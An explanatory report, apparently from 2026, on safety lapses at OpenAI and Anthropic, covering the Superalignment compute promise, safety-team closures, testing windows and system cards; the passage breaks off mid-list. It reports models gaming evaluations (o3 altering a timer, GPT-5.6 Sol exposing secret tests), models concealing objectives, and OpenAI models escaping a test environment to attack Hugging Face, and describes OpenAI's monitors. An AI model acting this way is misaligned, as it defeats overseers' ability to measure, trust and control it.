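# Documented safety lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic

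## The two companies and the case for independence

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. Both are based in San Francisco, and both began with a public promise to put safety first. They are the two leading standalone developers, meaning AI companies that are not divisions of a larger technology company. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups are integrated developers, which work inside companies that have other large businesses. People who worry about AI risk have long disagreed about whether standing alone makes a developer safer, and the two companies' safety lapses are directly relevant to that question. A safety lapse is a failure to keep a stated safety commitment, or the failure of a safeguard the company relied on.

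### Two founding promises

A group of researchers and technology investors announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders thought human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage. They wrote that when it came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

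OpenAI added a Charter in 2018 and still publishes it. The Charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that a late race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring into a more conventional for-profit business, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring. OpenAI left itself more room in *Our principles*, from April 2026, which says the company expects to revise its positions as it learns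 and promises to explain when and why it does so.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, quoted by Contrary Research, said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give them good values. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they took safety too lightly. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on.

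Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers need to work on "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. In its view, that requires an institution able to build such models and willing to put safety first. The company conceded that this research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It also wrote a public purpose into its incorporation papers. Willison (2026) traced the wording from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to the "long term benefit of humanity" in later versions. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

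DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to a larger company. Its founders started it in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, and Google merged it with its in-house lab, Google Brain, in 2023. The head of Google DeepMind reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google published 2026 staff messages from Pichai and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, in which Hassabis called the unit "the AI engine room of Google". Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also develops its models in-house and earns most of its money from advertising. At Google and Meta, an executive who also runs other businesses can overrule the AI unit, whereas nobody ranks above the company's own board at OpenAI or Anthropic.

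### Frameworks, system cards and evaluators

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test new models for, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, and which safeguards must be in place once a model reaches a given level of capability. These safeguards might be filters on the model's answers or defences against theft of the model. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

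A system card is the report a developer writes and publishes with a model. It usually covers the threats the company considered, its test results and its safeguards. For most models it is the fullest public account of testing. In 2026 Anthropic added Risk Reports, due every three to six months. Anthropic uses them to assess the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and to explain why it decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund welcome the added detail but object that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework" because it sets the goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact.

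A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. METR, an American nonprofit, is a prominent example. The developer gives the evaluator access to a model, sometimes before release and sometimes with internal documents. The weak point is that the developer usually decides how much to show and for how long. Anthropic's 2026 policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the model is exceptionally capable and the company has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic has since voluntarily gone further. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles an employee's.

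### The case that independence protects safety

A company that owns an AI lab will want the lab's models in its own products, on its own schedule. OpenAI's founders hoped to avoid both that pressure and pressure from shareholders. "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders," Altman said in 2017, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

Anthropic's handling of its first model shows what this freedom allows. The company trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, it had about 50 people at the time, and some of them feared that a release would push other labs to rush out chatbots with less testing. No parent company was waiting for a product, so Dario Amodei could hold the model back. But waiting did not prevent the race, which began that November when OpenAI, the other standalone developer,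 released ChatGPT.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the example of deciding whether to deploy an AI system, where directors may consider harm to outsiders as well as money for stockholders. This protects a board that wants to refuse a launch, but it does much less to restrain one that wants to go ahead, because the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Anthropic thought the legal form insufficient and created a trust to choose some of its directors.

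The need to keep staff may be the strongest part of the case. Good AI researchers are scarce, and leaders who recruited them on a promise of safety risk losing them by breaking it. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Amodei thinks this pressure also influences rival companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own recollection.

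Military contracts offer a rough comparison between AI companies with and without a parent company. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes sending Hassabis a proposal that policy staff then let stall. Google went on to sign a Pentagon deal with no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the researcher quit. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, including those two. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The comparison does not clearly favor independence, because OpenAI, which also has no parent, signed a contract too. The researcher considers the restrictions in OpenAI's contract stronger than those in Google's, but still weak.

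### The case that it does not

DeepMind's sale is an argument against independence. A book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the lab, describes how funding limits grew more uncomfortable until the founders sold. Peter Thiel, an early backer, had stopped investing by late 2012, partly because of the cost. Hassabis had little enthusiasm for joining Google, but he disliked raising money. A standalone developer has no search engine or advertising business to fund it through a lean year, and developers now need more money than DeepMind did.

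Investors can also change the arrangements meant to protect the mission, even without a parent company's authority. In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

Anthropic is in a more comfortable financial position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's share prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. He also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Those commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast, which in practice requires a steady supply of better models. He adds that Anthropic does not intend to slow frontier AI development on its own.

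The founders openly held that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Amodei grants that there is a "real tension" here, since a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, was unpersuaded by the 2023 statement of views because it doesn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all have strong incentives to accelerate. Employee share ownership complicates the argument that staff will hold the company to its mission, because they also gain when it grows.

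Safety may be good for business. Fortune (2026) attributes part of Anthropic's popularity with corporate customers to its focus on safety. But customers reward a reputation for safety, and they have few ways to check whether a company's practices match it.

Training a frontier model takes data centres that few firms own, and the cloud companies that own them have become investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all back Anthropic, which gives Google a stake in a direct rival of its own AI unit. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI. In the accounts examined in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft also received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct expense of serving customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Anthropic has limited its exposure by spreading its computing across Amazon,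 Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Anthropic's strategic partners also hold mainly non-voting shares. The suppliers' leverage alone does not prove that any of them has used it on a safety question.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a parent company puts more pressure on a lab than investors and customers do. Google has shown little sign of patience, although a rich parent could, in principle, afford to let its lab wait. It merged its two labs in 2023 to speed up its answer to ChatGPT, and in 2026 Pichai told staff that they "have to continue to move fast".

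### Four meanings of independence

The word "independence" covers four different relationships, and a developer can have one without the others.

- Independence of the company from a parent: no larger company can set its product plans or replace its leaders. The line can blur. When the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat left in 2026 to launch an independent public benefit corporation, Google became a founding investor and its cloud partner.
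- Independence of safety staff from product leaders: the people who test a model can get the time and computing power they need, and can delay a release that product executives want. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, quotes Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had no parent to blame for that.
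- Independence of the board from management and investors: directors can refuse a launch or dismiss a chief executive and make the decision stick. OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman in November 2023, and it was they who lost their positions. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake generally has the power to elect a majority of the board, but the founders control 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
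- Independence of evaluators from the company they test: outsiders can choose their own tests, see what they need to see and publish an unwelcome result.

The arguments for a developer being independent mostly concern the parent company it would otherwise have. But a developer without a parent may still let product executives overrule its safety staff, and one with a parent could give its safety staff a veto or grant outsiders access to its models. A safety lapse therefore counts against independence only if a parent would have made it less likely.

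### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders can check some claims about safety lapses far more easily than others. Four grades cover most of them.

Anthropic has admitted some facts itself. As Nolan reports, it told investors in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how reliably they act as people intend) "may decline as a result". An admission establishes that the company knew of a problem, but it may not establish how bad the problem is, since companies choose their words and list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

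OpenAI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely", as Gioino found by comparing the filings year by year. The meaning of the change is disputed. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed it, sees it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording serves the same goal. The new wording also closely matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so the deletion is weaker evidence of a change in priorities than it first appears.

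Reports from unnamed insiders are weaker evidence. Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson responded that the company remained true to its vision. The agreement of five people carries some weight, but readers cannot judge what they saw or what they might gain by talking. Readers can at least weigh the position and motives of a former employee who speaks on the record, as Leike did.

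The last grade is an allegation in a legal complaint. Gioino notes that plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence and wrongful death, among other things. A complaint presents one side's case, and its claims remain allegations unless the company admits them, documents confirm them or a court rules on them.

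## OpenAI's dedicated safety teams and the computing power promised to them

Since 2023 OpenAI has had four teams dedicated to the risks of advanced AI or to the company's mission of making it beneficial. It has closed three of them, and it disputes a report that it closed the fourth. Superalignment, the team Leike helped to lead, is the best documented case because OpenAI promised it a specific amount of computing power.

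### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. Its goal was to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Leike, who was already head of alignment.

At the time, developers aligned chatbots mainly by asking people which of several answers they preferred and training the model on their choices. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that he did not expect this to keep working, because it depends on people's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. A future model might write a program too complicated for its raters to check, and hide a flaw in it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then running it on a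 very large scale. To get there, the team would use AI to help people judge the work of other AI, and would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

This research needs a lot of computing power, or "compute", which mostly means time on specialized chips called GPUs. OpenAI stated its promise twice in the announcement. Right after introducing the team, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the 20 percent would be used over four years to work on superintelligence alignment. There it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

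Leike left the same ambiguity when he described the promise that month. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said the computing power was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He was clearer in August, when he told 80,000 Hours that the 20 percent was a share of everything OpenAI had access to and everything it had ordered, and was "not necessarily for this particular team". His team might develop a method, he said, and another team might use much of the allocation to run it at scale. OpenAI had limited the promise from the start by describing the new work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

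### What 20 percent was worth

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. It did not specify how it would divide that share over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports a source's complaint that nobody ever told the team which method applied. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year adding up to 20, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

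The two readings of the promise differ by a factor of four. Suppose everything OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could produce 100 units of computing in a year. A promise of 20 units in total would average 5 units a year over four years, while a promise of 20 units every year would total 80.

Either amount shrinks quickly as a share of a growing fleet. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives the company's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. The table assumes that the tripling continues and that the first year's fleet equals the July 2023 stock.

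| Year of the promise | Whole fleet, in units | Share if OpenAI gives 5 units a year | Share if OpenAI gives 20 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| 2024–25 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 2025–26 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 2026–27 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Over all four years, the promise comes to between 0.5 and 2 percent of OpenAI's computing. The true shares are probably lower, because these are based on gigawatts of electricity and newer chips do more computing per gigawatt. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year after allowing for better hardware. At that rate, the final year's share falls to between 0.08 and 0.3 percent. Counting chips on order in July 2023 would raise the shares. If OpenAI had ordered twice as much computing power as it was already running then, every share in the table would triple.

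In 2023, a listener of the 80,000 Hours podcast pointed out that the promised share would shrink as OpenAI's computing power grew. Leike replied that the right comparison was with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment, and that the promise was much more than a threefold increase. He was also "pretty confident" that a good plan would win the team more. He had a point about the absolute amount, since five percent of 0.2 gigawatts is 10 megawatts, a great deal for a team that had about 25 members left when it closed. But many people took "20 percent" to mean a lasting share of OpenAI's resources, which the company had not promised.

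### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

OpenAI reassesses its computing budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project can ask for "flex" compute, GPU capacity beyond their allocation. About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Superalignment received far less than 20 percent in the regular budget and that leadership routinely turned down its flex requests.

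Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Nobody in Kahn's account blames Microsoft or another investor.

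The sources disagree about when the team's computing shortages began. Five said the shortages got worse after the November 2023 board crisis, in which Sutskever voted to remove Altman. Sutskever did not return to work afterwards, and the team lost the one person with enough influence inside the company to win arguments over its allocation. Another source said the team had faced shortages from the beginning. The five sources' account would mean that the promise depended on Sutskever's influence and failed when he lost it, while the other account suggests that OpenAI may never have budgeted for the computing power it promised.

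The evidence is stronger than a single anonymous complaint, but it has gaps. The sources were close to the team and may have been biased, since research teams nearly always want more chips. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity that OpenAI's exit contracts put at risk. They agree that the team got nowhere near the promised 20 percent, but Kahn cites no budget documents and no figure for what it received.

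The promise also had more than three years left when the team closed, so OpenAI could still have technically kept it by providing a large amount of computing power near the end. That makes the article's claim that OpenAI "never delivered" hard to prove. The evidence better supports a narrower charge that OpenAI announced a striking number, gave the team no way to plan around it, and turned down requests for computing power when the team had received far less.

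### May 2024

Sutskever and Leike left almost together, and Fortune (2024) had reported both departures by 15 May. Their public explanations were very different. Sutskever said he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Leike published his reasons on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He did not mention the promised 20 percent, so his statement confirms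 on the record that the team was sometimes short of compute, but not by how much or whether OpenAI broke its promise.

OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reported that the company said it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts" to help meet its safety goals. OpenAI also said the change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, OpenAI was already breaking up the team before its leaders left, and their exits were not the original reason. Gizmodo (2024) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models. He left for Anthropic that August.

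Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach built on rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn interprets this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. Altman and Brockman also said it would be acceptable for safety requirements to delay releases. They did not address the claim that Leike's team had too few chips.

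More safety staff left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. His count is an estimate by a critic who was no longer at the company, and it depends on whose work qualifies as AGI safety.

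### OpenAI's later account of the promise

In a July 2024 letter from Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20 percent of its computing to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI replied that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company and was continuing to uphold it, but did not say how much computing it had used. NDTV reproduced a post in which Altman likewise described the promise as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

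OpenAI was right that it had not reserved the full 20 percent of computing power for one team. In its 2023 announcement, it said it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had said the same publicly well before the dispute. So OpenAI did not breach its commitment merely by giving the team less than 20 percent.

But the new account also widened the promise to cover safety work in general. In 2023 OpenAI had assigned the computing power to superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of current products as separate work. If any safety effort counts, OpenAI could meet the target partly with filters and abuse monitoring that ChatGPT would need anyway. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily take it to mean a fifth of the much larger amount of computing power OpenAI had in 2024. Whether OpenAI has kept the original promise depends on how much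 computing power all its teams together have used for superintelligence alignment, which the company has not published.

### The teams that followed

Superalignment was one of several safety teams at OpenAI. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) describes how the company divided the work in December 2023. Safety Systems handled the safe deployment of advanced models, Superalignment worked on future systems smarter than people, and Preparedness assessed models for safety risks. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment had broader responsibilities.

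The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", although he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He left mainly so that he could publish freely and work independently, and he praised the company's growing investment in safety culture. The closure is weak evidence of a safety lapse because OpenAI had made no public promise about the team and Brundage didn't accuse the company of neglecting it.

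Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, which Altman had announced on 25 September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed it "in recent weeks", reassigned its seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist". In TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson called this a routine reorganization at a fast-moving company and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere, but could not say exactly where. Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission, so its closure probably removed less technical safety work than the end of Superalignment did.

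In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive responsible for both safety and research would replace Heidecke. OpenAI has since given the title of head of safety to Saachi Jain.

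What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team is disputed. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain them. Dylan Scandinaro had led it only since February 2026, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

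*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Constantin's outlet admitted it should have sought comment before publishing.

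In both accounts, senior staff take responsibility for separate risk areas, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. In the original article, Constantin concluded that no single team now held "the whole picture". OpenAI replied that Jain oversees all of it. The spokesperson named no leader of Preparedness below her. That fits the Financial Times account better than it fits an unchanged team, but a company can reorganize a team without abolishing it. A shared budget or a joint assessment of each new model would be better evidence than the team's name that Preparedness survives.

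### Separate teams and dispersed safety work

OpenAI's defence of these changes deserves serious consideration, because some safety work does belong with the people who build and run the models. Leike thought so too, telling 80,000 Hours in 2023 that monitoring for abuse and blocking attempts to get around ChatGPT's safeguards happened "in the context of the ChatGPT product". A separate research group can recommend a safeguard but usually can't install one in another team's training system.

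The best evidence for OpenAI's approach comes from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts safety, security and research staff together, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. That probably exceeds anything Superalignment received, although OpenAI doesn't say how much of its computing it monitors. Research managers had to accept the cost and the delays, which is easier when safety is part of their own job.

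But OpenAI expanded this system only after the Hugging Face attack, and it acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. Even by the Financial Times' dates, OpenAI still had a dedicated Preparedness team when the attack happened, and the team did not prevent the failure. The attack therefore does not show that dispersing safety staff was the mistake.

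A separate team is most useful for problems that no current product has. Leike described Superalignment's task as solving "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". A product manager has little reason to spend scarce chips on those, and a researcher inside a product group will usually have something more urgent to do. A dedicated team can work on the same question for years and combine evidence across subjects. A model with moderate hacking skills and some ability to improve itself might worry a group that considers both, even if a specialist in either one would not be concerned. At OpenAI, Jain is now responsible for much of that work.

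A separate safety team also makes it easier to hold a company to its commitments. Outsiders could ask whether Superalignment got the computing power OpenAI had promised, and its leader could tell them that the team had struggled to get it. When a company spreads the same people across a dozen groups, few outsiders can tell whether it is spending more or less on safety.

Superalignment did not control its own computing budget, despite its famous leader and OpenAI's public promise. It had to request computing power from executives who also supplied the rest of OpenAI's research and could refuse. Safety specialists spread across other teams have the same problem and are less visible. OpenAI's case for integrating safety work into those teams is convincing for safeguards on models it is already training or selling. It is much weaker for long-term alignment research, where the company has never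 said how much of the promised computing power it has used.

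## Time allowed for testing before release

Safety staff need time to test a new model before its release, as well as enough computing power. People at OpenAI have complained since 2024 that they had too little time. There is less evidence on Anthropic, and it comes mostly from METR, but it suggests that outside testers get about as much time there as they did at OpenAI.

### What testers do with the time

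A model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions, more computing time or a better "scaffold", the software that lets it run programs and keep working on a long job. Testers call this search for a model's best performance "elicitation", and much of it is slow manual work. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) that a model completes half the time. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it checked many failed runs by hand and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A tester in a hurry would have missed this difference, although it did not change METR's conclusions.

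Testers also need the version that customers will get. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so outside testers may receive a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. If later training makes the model more capable, the test results understate what the released model can do.

Estimating worst-case misuse takes longer still. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to. To measure that ability, developers can test a "helpful-only" version trained to answer every request, or fine-tune the model by training it further on the kind of specialist material an attacker might collect. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment for such experiments, so OpenAI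 had outsiders review its methods instead. The review took several weeks and led the company to change its fine-tuning process.

A company needs time to act on what testers find. Windows Central cites a person familiar with the testing of GPT-4 who said that dangerous capabilities were discovered two months into testing.

### The reported windows

Most of the public evidence about OpenAI comes from two newspaper reports. The Washington Post covered GPT-4o in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. The Financial Times covered the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes that report. OpenAI gave a firmer figure for outside testing in its o3 system card. For Anthropic, METR stated how long it had access in its September 2026 summaries for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

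| Model | Time allowed | Source | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Up to six months | Financial Times | Reported by unnamed sources |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week for tests of catastrophic risk | Washington Post | Reported by unnamed sources, one of them speaking for the testing team |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days for some testers | Financial Times | Reported by eight unnamed sources |
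| o3 (April 2025) | 15 days for METR, on earlier checkpoints | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 10 business days for METR | METR | Documented |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 10 business days for METR | METR | Documented |

The six months given for GPT-4 probably covers everything from the first tests to the launch, while the week given for GPT-4o covers one set of tests, so the drop in testing time looks steeper than it was. The periods METR had to test o3 and the two Claude models are easier to compare.

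### GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date and invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

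A representative of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a milder account. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". He had expected the problem, and in April he agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyze the results.

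OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Nobody in the article claims that GPT-4o was dangerous, and employees had expected it to pass. The fallback plan was a real safeguard, but it also shows how firm the launch date was, because OpenAI would have responded to an alarming result by launching a different version on the same date. Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

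Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the newspaper's report to eight people familiar with the matter. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, and one of them used the word "reckless". The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

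The report also said that OpenAI had committed to specialized misuse tests, including fine-tuning, but had run them only on older, less capable models. It added that OpenAI was testing checkpoints instead of the models it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

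OpenAI's system card for o3, published a few days later, partly answers these complaints. The company tested checkpoints throughout training, then ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates. It also did some custom training, for example to create a helpful-only version with the model's refusals removed. That is a weaker test than teaching the model specialist biology, and OpenAI acknowledged that its results were a lower bound on what the model could do.

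In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator was more than two weeks. That is consistent with the 15 days METR spent on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, though other testers could have had only days. METR thought its own time was short. In a passage reproduced in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, it wrote that it had used only simple scaffolds and that more effort would probably raise o3's scores. METR did find that o3 cheated in 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task by tampering with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer so that its program seemed implausibly fast.

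### Missing and late system cards

OpenAI has published some system cards late. GPT-4o's card appeared in August 2024, about three months after the launch. The outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research tested the model only after OpenAI had released its text version. In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its card.

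OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and so would not have a separate card. Exempting minor models is reasonable, since a full card for every small update would take up testers' time for little benefit. But OpenAI alone decided that GPT-4.1 qualified for the exemption, and without a card outsiders had little evidence for checking that decision.

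Anthropic usually publishes a card with each major model, but its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 came late. The company released the model on 5 February 2026, and the report, which assesses whether the model might secretly undermine the people using it, is dated 11 February. METR (2026) read an unredacted version and published an outside review on 12 March. Customers had been using the model for five weeks by then, so the review could not have influenced the decision to release it.

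### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had much deeper access by June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, which dealt with the earlier complaint about testing unfinished models. It also provided a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and told METR about incidents during internal use.

METR still could not get a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

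- Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40.
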